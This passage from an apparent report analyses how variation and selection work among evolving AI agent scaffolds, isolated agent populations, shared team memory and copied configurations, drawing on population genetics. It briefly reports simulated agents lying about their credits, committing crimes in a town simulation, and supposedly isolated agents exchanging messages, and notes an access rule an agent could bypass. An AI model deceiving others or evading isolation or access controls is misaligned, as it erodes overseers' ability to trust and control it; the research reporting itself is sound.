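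New tasks can also remove the advantage. Liu and colleagues took scaffolds that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them unchanged on part of SWE-bench Pro. The scaffold from the earlier system, which did not compare lineages, scored 13.3%, below the starting scaffold's 16.7%. Liu and colleagues' own scaffold scored 26.7%. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that a scaffold-evolution method called Meta-Harness improved results on the tasks used for evolution but lowered them on a different benchmark.

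### Whether the group is the unit of evolution

Weng and colleagues describe the group of agents as "the fundamental unit of evolution", but their algorithms don't support this description. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) repeats the idea in its review of the field.

The program scores each agent individually and picks the two highest-ranked agents in the whole archive as parents. Their offspring enter the archive separately, and the next two parents may have been created in different rounds and never paired before. A pair lasts for one round and no later pair descends from it as a unit, so pairs have neither reproductive success of their own nor group heritability. The agents don't work together on tasks either, so they aren't a team.

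The members affect each other, which satisfies Sober and Wilson's condition for a group. But nothing keeps them together or makes them succeed or fail together, as Clarke requires. Suppose one agent's scaffold makes it write unusually clear logs but solve slightly fewer tasks. The offspring of both parents benefit from reading the logs, but only that agent's lineage has the lower task score. Since the program ranks agents by their own results, it would tend to favor the partner's lineage, just as selection within teams worked against the checking habit in the sixteen-agent example.

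A more accurate description is selection on individual agents, with learning between lineages. Each new agent inherits its code from one parent and some of its ideas from another.

The researchers argue more broadly that "AI agents are not biological individuals", so there is no reason to restrict their evolution to biological patterns. Agents can exchange records and tools directly, without reproducing, and can combine skills from unrelated lineages. This is a good argument for sharing, and the results support it, but it doesn't show that groups evolve as units, because the program still scores and copies single agents. A designer could make pairs evolve as units by scoring them on how well they do together and copying the best pairs whole.

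### Sharing inside groups that stay apart

Whether sharing erases the differences between groups depends on who shares with whom. For example, suppose eight agents are in four pairs and one agent invents a useful tool. An agent scores 1 if it has the tool and 0 if it doesn't.

| Situation | Total variance | Variance between pairs | Between-group share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has the tool | 0.109 | 0.047 | 0.43 |
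| Its partner has learned it too | 0.188 | 0.188 | 1 |
| All eight agents have it | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

When the inventor's partner learns the tool, the difference between pairs becomes four times as large and the difference within the pair disappears. If the pairs then stay apart, a program or a buyer can choose between one pair with the tool and three without it. If the members instead regroup every round and keep sharing, everyone eventually learns the tool, so there is nothing left to choose between. Weng and colleagues used the second arrangement, drawing each round's parents from the common archive.

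Several 2026 systems divide their agents or programs into separate populations, usually called islands. In *CUCo* (2026), each island starts from a different version of a program, and the best programs from each island periodically move to others. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each of three islands its own long-running agent, which periodically sees summaries of its neighbors' best programs and decides whether to use them. The system evolves programs for jobs such as packing bins or scheduling machines, but doesn't change the agents' scaffolds. It returns the single best program from any island, so whole islands are never selected.

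*PACEvolve* (2026) notes that systems with several islands commonly replace their worst performers with copies of the best at fixed intervals, which spreads success quickly but removes a distinct line of work with each replacement. *PACEvolve* instead waits until an island stops improving, then either returns it to an earlier point in its own search or combines its work with another island's. An island that is ahead of all the others tends to return to its own earlier work because it has little to gain from the others.

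Separate branches can also specialize. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds in parallel branches, each assigned a kind of task such as numerical work or databases. It merges branches that solve different tasks and keeps the merged scaffold only if it solves everything its parents solved. On 41 new command-line tasks, four specialist scaffolds solved 24, 25, 26 and 27. The merged scaffold solved 28, but a lead of one task may be luck. On browser tasks, DarwinX tried merging repeatedly and rejected every merged scaffold, which suggests that some branches had become too different to combine. The branches were only partly isolated, because they shared a memory of which changes had worked and which had failed.

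*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which comes closer to judging whole lineages. It chooses which agent to build on by the combined results of that agent and all its descendants, a set that biologists call a clade. Suppose one agent solves 4 of 10 tasks but its clade solves 70 of 100, while another solves 6 of 10 and its clade 40 of 100. The program will usually build on the first agent, because its code has led to better successors. But clades are nested inside one another, and the program still copies one agent at a time, so separate groups do not compete.

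Isolation alone doesn't guarantee that lineages survive. Strong selection can remove the differences between them even when each agent inherits from a single parent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), new agents inherited altered prompts from existing ones. When the market selected on token use, an average of 1.3 founding lineages survived, and the largest accounted for 93% of the final agents. When it selected on accuracy, an average of 5.1 survived, and the largest accounted for 47%. In a neutral condition, the largest accounted for 32%.

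A vendor can run one search for all its customers or a separate search for each. A single search with shared records would find good scaffolds sooner and give every customer nearly the same agent. Separate searches would repeat a lot of work and cost perhaps $13,000 each on a benchmark like SWE-bench, but each could find a different scaffold, which the vendor could copy exactly. Sharing records within each customer's search, but not between customers, would keep much of the speed while preserving the differences between customers' agents.

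## Separate populations of language-model agents

A separate search for each customer produces different agents only if the searches reach different results. Researchers have tested whether this happens by letting isolated populations of language-model agents adapt for many rounds. When every population starts from the same model and prompt, any difference between them comes from chance. Other experiments deliberately vary the model or prompt.

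### Five runs of the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) uses a game in which twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round the program pairs them up, and one member of each pair, the donor, decides how much to give the other, who receives twice that amount. Giving makes the population richer, but an agent that keeps its units while others give ends up ahead. No two agents meet twice, so a donor can't expect the recipient to repay it. The donor can only go by the recipient's record, which covers how much the recipient gave in the last round, how much that earlier partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

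Vallinder and Hughes ran five populations of agents on each of three models from 2024. All agents in a population used the same model, and each population ran for ten generations. A generation lasted 12 rounds, after which the program kept the six richest agents and discarded the rest. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy.

Average final resources rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, changed little for Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, and fell in all five runs for GPT-4o agents. One first-generation Claude agent opened with a donation of 40%, and one from the tenth generation opened with 62%. The corresponding GPT-4o agents opened with 20% and 6%.

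Three of the five Claude populations became cooperative and two did not, although all five had identical settings and differed only in the random sampling of the model's words. Agents in the cooperative runs gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the failed runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population below some threshold of initial generosity ends in mutual selfishness. But if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would still have been the two least generous at the start one time in ten, so five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

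The models tested in the donor game are now several generations old. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini on three other games in which selfish choices hurt the group. It modelled users who see how much other people's agents earn and copy the successful ones. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games. In groups of four, selection between groups partly restored cooperation in two of them. This fits the earlier calculation that, when teams are drawn at random, the share of variance between teams shrinks as teams grow. Because the study used the providers' smaller models and different games, it doesn't show that newer models cooperate less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

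### A market with a neutral control

The donor game can't show why cooperation rose. Selection may have kept the more generous agents, which it favoured in six generations of the best Claude run and two of the best GPT-4o run. But a model may also write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes raise this second possibility but did not test it. A test would need a population in which the model rewrites strategies as before but survival is random.

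*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes such a condition. Each population had twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. The researchers created the starting prompts by having the model rewrite one short instruction twenty times. In each of 25 rounds, all agents solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. There were three conditions, with ten runs of each:

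- In the accuracy market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one.
- In the token market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token it wrote.
- In the neutral condition there was no money, and the program removed two randomly chosen agents per round.

In the markets, agents started with 1,000 units, and the program removed those that went bankrupt. It replaced each one with a new agent whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral condition, it picked the prompt to copy at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the prompts in all three conditions, with instructions only to vary them and no mention of the market. The agents never learned the payment rules.

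| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 to round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The neutral condition separates three causes of change. Drift, or change by luck, pushes some runs up and others down, so it spreads them apart without moving their average much. A bias in the rewriting moves all the runs in the same direction. Selection accounts for any remaining difference between a market and the neutral condition.

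Accuracy in the neutral runs rose by 29 percentage points with no reward for it, about half as much as in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, but they can't rule out that the model tends to make prompts more elaborate. This tendency would probably explain less than half of the rise in the accuracy market, because agents there went bankrupt less than half as often as the neutral condition removed them, so the model had fewer chances to rewrite prompts. The researchers attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but not the increase in tokens in the accuracy market, because the final figure was too close to the neutral one.

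Selection in the token market outweighed the apparent bias. It favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Accuracy and token use correlated at 0.82 across all 1,751 agents.

Drift also eliminated about two thirds of the founding lineages in the neutral runs, where an average of 6.7 out of 20 survived to the end. Two isolated populations can therefore lose different founders purely by chance.

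### Why the rewriting bias makes populations alike

Drift alone makes isolated populations diverge. A rewriting bias can bring them back together because the same model, with the same tendencies, rewrites the prompts in every population. Suppose each population is a single lineage and z is some trait of its prompt, such as how much working it asks for. If the model prefers prompts with a value of m, each rewrite gives

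z′ = m + h(z − m) + e,

where e is a random change and h, between 0 and 1, is the part of a prompt's distance from m that survives one rewrite. If h is 1, the model has no preference and the rewritten prompt differs from the original only by chance. If h is 0, the model ignores the original and writes what it would have written anyway.

If two populations start with z at 30 and 70, and m is 60 and h is 0.8, the expected gap between them shrinks by a fifth with each rewrite. After ten rewrites it is 40 × 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 4, and both populations are close to 60, although they never exchanged anything.

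The bias also limits how far chance can separate populations. If e has a standard deviation of 5, lineages with h = 1 have a standard deviation of 15.8 after ten rewrites, and it keeps growing. With h = 0.8, it levels off at about 8.3. A lower h also means lower group heritability.

These numbers are invented. The market experiment is evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushes prompts in a particular direction, but not that they settle at a particular point, because every population started from the same instruction. A direct test would start neutral populations from different prompts and measure whether they converge. Until then, finding the same strategy in several isolated populations isn't enough to show that selection favoured it.

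### Which conventions separate populations adopt

Even when nobody rewrites prompts, separate populations of agents running the same model can converge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. The program repeatedly picks two agents from a population of 24 and asks each to choose a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if they choose the same letter and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers only its last five interactions and doesn't know that it belongs to a population.

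Every population settled on one letter, and did so by round 15 with all but the oldest model. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations systematically chose "A" because individual agents already preferred it. Without such a preference, separate populations should have settled on different letters, since any letter works equally well. With a list of ten letters that didn't include "A", different runs settled on different letters, but some letters won more often than others. Two runs were therefore more likely to agree than the one time in ten expected if each letter were equally likely to win, but agreement was not certain. The preferred letters varied between models.

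Some of this agreement comes from a bias that doesn't show up when researchers test one agent alone. With only Q and M to choose from, agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is consistent with no preference. An agent that matched its partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that failed to match almost always switched. A preference for M appeared in the third interaction, when agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. These differences compound as agents interact, and populations come to favour M.

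A population that settles on the letter its model favours less may not keep it. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Depending on the model and the letter, the newcomers needed to make up between 2% and 67% of the population to change the convention, and the favoured letter was harder to displace. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any newcomers. Isolating populations therefore preserves a difference that arose by chance only if the model doesn't favour one alternative too strongly.

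The choice of letter has no effect on the score, so selection can't act on it. Conventions would matter more if some made work faster or safer, or if agents from two populations had to cooperate.

### How much of the variation is chance

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, measured the effects of the model, the starting prompts and chance in one experiment. Each society of agents fishes from a shared lake. Agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, can give up some of their own payoff to punish others, and see how their peers have done. In each round they propose rules for the group and vote on them, and everyone receives the winning rule. Nobody tells them how their actions affect their payoffs. A society fails when the fish run out or an agent starves, and the researchers stopped the surviving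 societies after 50 rounds.

Researchers tested seven models with altruistic, selfish or mixed starting prompts. An altruistic agent might be told to preserve the lake for future generations, and a selfish one to catch as much as possible. Each combination of model and prompt type had ten runs in a lake where fish grew back quickly and ten in one where they grew back slowly.

| Source of variation in survival time | Fast-growing fish | Slow-growing fish |
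|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28% | 6% |
| Starting prompts | 2% | 2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompts | 4% | 11% |
| Differences between runs with the same settings | 66% | 81% |

The last row, which is 100% minus the published shares, is the largest in both lakes. Societies with the same model and the same kind of starting prompt often survived for very different lengths of time. Part of this variation comes from the random assignment of particular sentences to agents, and the rest from the random sampling of the models' words.

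When fish grew back quickly, the base model affected how long a society lasted much more than the starting prompts did. DeepSeek-R1 societies often lasted the full 50 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o societies typically lasted about 30 whichever prompts they started with. How uniform the text of the agents' norms became also depended more on the model than on whether the prompts were altruistic or selfish, and models from the same provider ended up with similarly uniform norms. When fish grew back slowly, altruistic prompts helped the larger models but not the smaller ones, which overfished early under either kind of prompt.

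Small differences in how agents influence one another also affected how long societies survived. In a further test, societies that could neither vote on rules nor see how their peers had done survived an average of 16.2 rounds, compared with 21.0 across all versions tested. Selfish societies that voted but could not see their peers' results lasted 38.2 rounds. The researchers suggest that imitating peers can destabilize a selfish population because agents copy whoever is doing well in the short run.

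### Parallel societies on different base models

A longer simulation produced larger differences between models. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. Agents could move between more than 40 locations, use over 120 tools, and vote on laws at a town hall. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but agents could still commit them. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models.

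| Model | Agents alive on day 15 | Articles added to the constitution | Crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Rising throughout |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Rising until the population died out |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Few |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | Rising at first, then level |

The Grok population died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents never voted on a proposal and rarely cooperated. The towns' crime rates diverged within the first week, so a company could probably have told the towns apart long before the end.

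The ranking depends on what the observer measures. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to have run out of credits and asked others for help while it still had some. Selection between such societies would therefore favour different models depending on whether customers counted broken rules or false statements.

The results for each town come from one run. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs had the same broad outcomes with different numbers, but not how many runs there were or how widely the numbers varied. They also work for the company that built the platform, and they chose the cheaper models from each provider. Still, the towns' broad outcomes were far enough apart that the base model probably caused most of the difference.

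A model's behaviour also depended on which other models were in the town. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed one, while the share for Claude agents rose from zero to 0.04%. The Grok comparison is rough, because the all-Grok town lasted only a few days and the mixed town had only three Grok agents. Still, it suggests that a buyer can't predict how a mixed team will behave by averaging how each model behaves in a team made up only of that model.

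### Norms that agents learn from their group

Two groups that share a model and prompt can still behave differently if their members have seen different things. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then gave the agents a choice that also let them keep points, and measured how many more points they gave to their own group than to the other.

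A group name alone produced a difference of about two points. A history of ten rounds added roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models in the study. To find out why, Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own group 9.0 points more than the other when the record showed each group favouring itself, and 9.0 points less when the record showed its group favouring the other. Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have observed in their group and have no fixed loyalty to the group.

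Different histories can make groups behave very differently, but groups left to themselves don't necessarily develop different histories. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, opened every game with an even split. It therefore saw an even split in the history, and it split the points evenly again in 590 of 592 replies after real rounds. When given a written history of favouritism, it favoured its own group by 5.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 followed a history in which its group favoured outsiders but barely followed one in which its group favoured itself. Separate populations of these newer models would probably all arrive at even sharing unless someone supplied a different history.

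To see how readily agents change groups, Chen set up three groups of very unequal wealth and offered every agent a free move to another group, keeping its own wealth. Agents on eight of the 15 models rejected every offer, and agents on six others accepted at most 10%. Even agents in the poorest group moved no more than 8% of the time, and they usually said they stayed because fellow members had been good to them. An invitation from the richest other group had more effect on weaker models, drawing away 93% of GPT-4o agents but at most 3% of agents on GPT-5.4, o3 and several others.

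When members of their own group excluded and robbed them, between 92% and 100% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave. On 14 models, agents who changed groups favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. Moving members between groups might therefore blur the groups' differences less than moving genes between animal populations does, though Chen measured only favouritism and not other habits.

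### Which differences survive copying

Whether each of these differences survives copying depends on where the system stores it.

| Source of the difference | Where the difference is recorded | Whether it survives copying |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The model's weights | Exactly, until the provider withdraws the model |
| Starting prompts | Text files | The text survives exactly, but its effect can be small or depend on the model |
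| Chance early in a run | Strategies, adopted rules or recent memory | Only if the vendor copies these too |
| Group norms | Records of how members treated one another | Probably, if the new agents receive the records |

Using different base models produced the clearest lasting differences in these experiments, but teams that share a model can differ only through the other three sources.

The fishing experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when a vendor copies the model and the starting prompts but nothing the agents developed during the run. The settings accounted for 34% of the variation in survival time where fish grew back quickly and 19% where they grew back slowly. Copies of a society that survived unusually long would therefore keep, on average, about a third of its lead in the first case and a fifth in the second. These figures are a little high because, with ten runs per combination,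 some chance variation gets counted as an effect of the settings.

A vendor could preserve more by copying the agents' own text. In the donor game, the surviving agents' written strategies contain the results of ten generations of adaptation, and the vendor can copy them word for word. If it asks a model to adapt them for each new customer, the rewriting bias affects every copy. In the naming game, a convention exists only in the agents' memories of their last five interactions, so new agents with empty memories would choose again and usually settle on the favoured letter.

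Chen's written histories come close to testing whether norms can be copied, because agents followed a record of events they had not experienced. The record has to include other members' behaviour. GPT-6 Astra favoured its own group by 5.0 points when it saw only what others had done, and by 0.2 points when it saw only its own past choices. A vendor that copied each agent's private notes but not the shared log would probably lose the norm.

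## Memory kept separate or shared between teams

What a copied team inherits depends partly on where the original team's memory sits and which agents read it.

Agent memory is information that a scaffold saves outside the model and adds to the prompt when an agent needs it. A model's weights don't change between calls, so an agent without memory starts each session with no information from earlier ones. Memory can hold customer facts, past decisions, user preferences, or procedures that worked before. Its scope is the set of agents that can read it.

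| Scope | Who reads the memory | Effect on variation |
|---|---|---|
| One session | One agent, until the session ends | No lasting differences |
| One agent | That agent, in every session | Teammates can grow apart |
| One team | Every agent in the team | Teammates become alike, and teams can differ |
| One customer | All of the customer's teams | The customer's teams become alike, and customers can differ |
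| All of a vendor's customers | Every team that the vendor runs | All teams become alike |

Companies have a practical reason to share memory within a team. O'Reilly's *Why Multi-Agent Systems Need Memory Engineering* describes a typical failure when agents don't share memory. One agent finishes a subtask, a second repeats it with slightly different settings, and a third receives both results and makes up an explanation for the mismatch.

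### Tencent's Team Memory

Tencent, the Chinese technology company, released Team Memory in August 2026 as an extension of its open-source project TencentDB Agent Memory. Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, calls it a beta, while Open Source For You's *Tencent Cloud Open Sources TencentDB Agent Memory v2.0* (2026) calls the version released on 3 August stable. It stores four kinds of item:

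- Chat Memory keeps facts, preferences and decisions from conversations. The system condenses them in four layers, from the raw conversation up to a lasting profile of the user.
- A Skill is a procedure taken from completed work, such as a successful troubleshooting session.
- The LLM-Wiki turns documents into linked pages.
- The Code-Graph indexes a codebase, so that an agent can check what a change might affect.

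Each item has one of four visibility settings. A private item is open only to its owner, and a team item is open to everyone on the team. A restricted item is open to chosen users, roles or agents, and an agent item is open to one agent. New items start as private, so teammates' memories stay different until somebody shares them.

Agents receive only some of what they are allowed to read. When a user opens a session, they choose the team, the agent and the task, and the system retrieves what is relevant. A research agent might get market reports while a programming agent gets the Code-Graph. These differences are between agents on the same team, so they add nothing to the variation between teams if every customer equips its researchers and programmers in the same way.

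The contents of memory can still differ a lot between teams, because a team can build its first memories from its existing code and documents, which no other company has. According to a Tencent Cloud press release, *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026), the memory stays usable when the customer changes the underlying model or framework. If this is true, it can preserve a team's differences after the provider has retired the base model and its fine-tunes. However, a procedure recorded with one model may work less well with another, as happens with prompts.

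### What happens when a stored fact is wrong

Team Memory records the owner, version, status and usage history of each item, and people can review a Skill before sharing it. But Kerner found nothing in the documentation about correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already read and reused, or about what to do when two agents' memories disagree.

In an example from Unblocked's *Team Memory Hubs for AI Agents*, one agent stores the fact that a service uses REST, a common way for programs to exchange data, and a teammate's agent later stores that the company now requires a different one, gRPC. Both facts stay in the store, and the next piece of code depends on which one the search happens to return. Unblocked sells a competing product, but Kerner quotes several developers who raised the same concern within hours of the launch.

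Other memory systems resolve conflicts by overwriting. Li and Luo (2026), in *StateFuse*, criticize this approach for hiding disagreement in a way that is hard to inspect or correct. They propose keeping the full history and storing each conflict as a separate item. Overwriting also makes teammates more alike, because only one version remains to read after each conflict.

A wrong fact in one agent's private memory affects that agent's work. In a memory shared by a team, it can affect every member, so the team does worse than others, and a customer can notice and drop that team. Errors in team memory therefore create variation between teams. If the wrong fact is in a memory that all of a vendor's teams read, they all get worse together, and comparing them won't reveal the problem.

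### Memory that belongs to one user or one customer

Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets its Claude models save files and read them in later conversations. Its documentation advises developers to delete files that nobody has opened for a long time and to remove sensitive data before saving. Unblocked describes the tool as scoped to one user in one application, like the saved sessions in OpenAI's software kit for building agents. Mistakes and useful discoveries in such a memory both stay with that user, so five colleagues' agents may each have to work out how to build the company's software.

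Cloudflare's *Agent Memory*, in private beta, has wider scopes that cover users, organizations and particular subject areas.

Vendors have good reason to keep customers' data apart, since most of the deployed systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues handled confidential or sensitive data. Tencent Cloud's *Multi-Agent Shared Memory and Project Collaboration*, the guide to a separate database product, describes a design that enforces this separation by labeling every record with the tenant, or customer, it belongs to. Agents can keep records to themselves, share them within a project or, at most, share them with all agents of the same tenant. The guide recommends separate projects for different lines of business, which can also keep one customer's teams distinct from one another.

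The database checks each row against an access rule before returning it. In the guide's sample code, the rule looks up which projects an agent belongs to and identifies the agent by a variable set in the same database session. An agent that could run its own database commands could therefore set the variable to another agent's name. The sample rule also doesn't check whether a record is marked private, so on its own it would show private records to the whole project. A company that copied this code without adding to it would have less separation than its settings suggest.

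### The island model

A standard way to work out how much mixing it takes to make groups alike is the island model from population genetics, which goes back to Sewall Wright. The model has many groups of N members each. In every generation, a fraction m of each group's members are newcomers drawn at random from the other groups. Chance makes the groups drift apart and newcomers make them more alike, until the two effects balance.

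*The effect of innovation and sex-specific migration on neutral cultural differentiation* (Yeaman, Bshary and Lehmann, 2011) adapts the model to traits that animals learn from one another, and this version also suits agents. Suppose that in each round every agent copies its way of handling duplicate invoices from a randomly chosen teammate, and then a few agents move between teams. Let F be the correlation between two teammates in this trait. In large teams, F equals the between-group share.

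Two teammates have a common source only if neither has just arrived, which has probability (1 − m)². They may then have copied the same agent, with probability 1/N. If they copied different agents, those two were already correlated by F. Once F has stopped changing,

F = (1 − m)² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × F].

When m is small and N is large, the solution is approximately

F ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + 2Nm),

where Nm is the number of newcomers per team per round. *Covariance of pairwise differences on a multi-species coalescent tree* gives the same relation, solved for Nm. Some textbooks have 4Nm instead, because animals carry two copies of most genes. An agent has one way of handling an invoice, so the factor here is 2.

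| Newcomers per team per round (Nm) | Between-group share | Compared with the threshold of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | Far above |
| 1 | 0.33 | Equal |
| 10 | 0.05 | Far below |

The threshold is for the spread of the checking habit in the sixteen-agent example. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives the general condition that the strength of selection on groups, divided by the strength of selection inside them, must exceed (1 − F)/F. In the island model, (1 − F)/F equals 2Nm, where Nm is the number of newcomers a team takes in per round. The ratio of strengths in the example was 2, so the habit spreads if a team takes in fewer than one newcomer per round. One newcomer dilutes a large team less, but a large team also drifts more slowly, so team size doesn't matter.

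The approximation is poor for small teams. In a team of four, each agent is a quarter of its own team's average, which raises the between-group share. The exact share is 0.43 with one newcomer per round and falls to a third at about 1.7 newcomers per round.

If the vendor copies whole teams, the threshold doesn't apply and selection acts on the variance that remains between teams, which would still be very small with ten newcomers per round.

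### Opposite effects inside and between teams

The full version of the same equation, by Yeaman and colleagues, replaces 1/N with the probability that two teammates learned from the same source. A memory that the whole team reads raises this probability, because many agents copy one entry instead of each copying a different teammate.

In teams of 20 with one newcomer per round, F is 0.32 if agents copy random teammates and (1 − m)², or 0.90, if they all follow the same entry in the team's memory. Team memory thus offsets a good deal of mixing. Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008) describe the same effect in animals and people in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping*. When the young learn from a few teachers instead of their own parents, variation falls within groups and rises between them.

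Memory shared between teams raises the effective migration rate, m. An agent that adopts a method from another team's notes affects its own team as a newcomer bringing that method would. The teams therefore become more alike even if no agents move between them.

*Model 7*, a simulation from an online course on cultural evolution, starts with two groups, one where every agent uses method A and one where every agent uses method B. When 10% of agents change places at random in each round, both groups end up half A and half B. The gap between them shrinks by a tenth per round, so it halves about every seven rounds. If only 1% change places, the groups end up the same way, but the gap takes about 69 rounds to halve.

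Helping can fail to spread even when a large share of the variation is between groups. In the baseline model of Lehmann and colleagues, groups with more helpers produce more young, but each group has room for only N adults, so the extra young partly crowd out their own groupmates. Helping then spreads only if it increases the helper's own output, no matter how little the groups mix. Teams of AI agents are in a similar position when each customer keeps one team of fixed size. A better team serves its customer better, but its traits become more common among all teams only if someone installs more teams like it.

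Lehmann and colleagues also compared two ways a learned habit can spread. If groups with helpers leave more offspring and individuals copy habits within their group, helping spreads more easily than it would through genes. If individuals imitate whoever is doing well, including members of other groups, helping spreads less easily than through genes, and selection can even favour harming groupmates. This is because offspring that move to another group free up room in the old one, whereas an imitated habit also stays where it began, so competition within a successful group is stronger. Entries in a shared memory behave like imitated habits, so a team whose rivals can read its notes keeps the notes but loses the advantage they gave it.

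### Where the island model fits poorly

In the island model, newcomers arrive independently, so different teams receive different ones and some differences always remain. A shared memory, however, gives every team the same entry. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance per round of adopting a particular entry and returns to an older method only by copying a teammate. On average, 36% of agents still use other methods after 20 rounds, and 5% after 60. Eventually no variation is left within or between teams. The island model's figures are therefore too optimistic for a memory that all teams read.

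Agents also choose what they take from memory, whereas newcomers in the model arrive at random and their traits don't affect success. Yeaman and colleagues point out that selection can raise or lower the between-group share, depending on whether the same trait is favoured everywhere. In one version of *Model 7*, members of the first group tend to adopt A and members of the second tend to adopt B. With 10% mixing per round and an equally strong preference, the groups settle at about 70% and 30% A instead of becoming identical, and the between-group share is about 0.16. An insurer's team and a software team that search one memory for different things could stay distinct in the same way, but two insurers' teams probably want the same entries.

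In another version of the simulation, groups stay different because agents conform, even though neither method is better. Each agent looks at three members of its group and is more likely to adopt the majority's method than the majority's share of the three would suggest. Newcomers therefore give up their old habits.

Models also rewrite memories. Tencent Cloud's database guide recommends periodically having a large model summarize and compress old records. If one model does this for every team, its biases push all the memories in the same direction, much as rewriting probably pushed prompts in the simulated market. Yeaman and colleagues found that independent invention makes groups alike as effectively as migration does, because members of different groups invent the same thing. With teams of 20 and 1% newcomers per round, F is 0.71. If 5% of the agents who lack a method also invent it independently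 each round, F drops to 0.28. Isolated teams on the same base model may therefore converge because the model tends to find the same solution.

Finally, the formula describes groups that have been mixing for a long time. *Non-equilibrium estimates of gene flow inferred from nuclear genealogies* criticizes geneticists' use of it on recently separated species, which are still alike because they had a common ancestor. Teams that a vendor has just installed from one configuration also start out nearly identical, and they take many rounds to reach the share that the formula predicts.

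### Evidence from experiments with agents

Experiments with language models support the part of the argument about sharing within a group. Ashery and colleagues ran a naming game with 24 agents in each population. If the agents had chosen letters at random, about 4% of the variation would have been between populations. By the end, every member of a population used the same letter, so any remaining variation was between populations.

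Chen found that GPT-6 Astra learned favouritism from other members' choices and hardly at all from its own. This points to the same conclusion, although Chen had scripted the other members' choices.

There is less evidence about sharing between groups. Pooling experience among coding agents gave the best ones nearly the same ancestry, but those agents were not teams. None of these experiments compared teams that shared one memory with teams that had separate memories, so the expectation that sharing reduces variation between teams rests mainly on the models above. A vendor could test this cheaply by giving half of its new teams a common memory and the other half separate ones, then assigning all of them the same tasks for a few months.

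Such a test would also have to check that the separate teams were isolated in practice, not just by design. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages during a test.

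## Copying a successful configuration to other customers

A shared memory spreads useful entries one at a time among existing teams. A vendor can spread much more by installing one team's whole configuration for another customer. Teams reproduce by being copied, so selection between teams can't continue without copying. But copying also makes teams alike, so each round leaves less variation for the next round of selection.

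### How configurations spread

How much of a successful team reaches the next customer depends on what people copy.

| What people copy | Who copies it | What usually stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| A template with prompts, tools and orchestrator | The vendor, for each new customer | Stored memory and the customer's data |
| A skill, which is a packaged procedure | Customers and developers | The model, orchestrator and memory |
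| An instruction file for coding agents | Developers, from other projects or public collections | Everything except the text |
| The knowledge of the vendor's engineers | The engineers, who rebuild one client's system for the next | Whatever they forget or change |

A template can preserve nearly all of a team's design, because the vendor copies files. Engineers who rebuild a system by hand copy it less exactly and, like a model rewriting a prompt, probably shift each version towards their own habits. This would make their clients' systems more alike.

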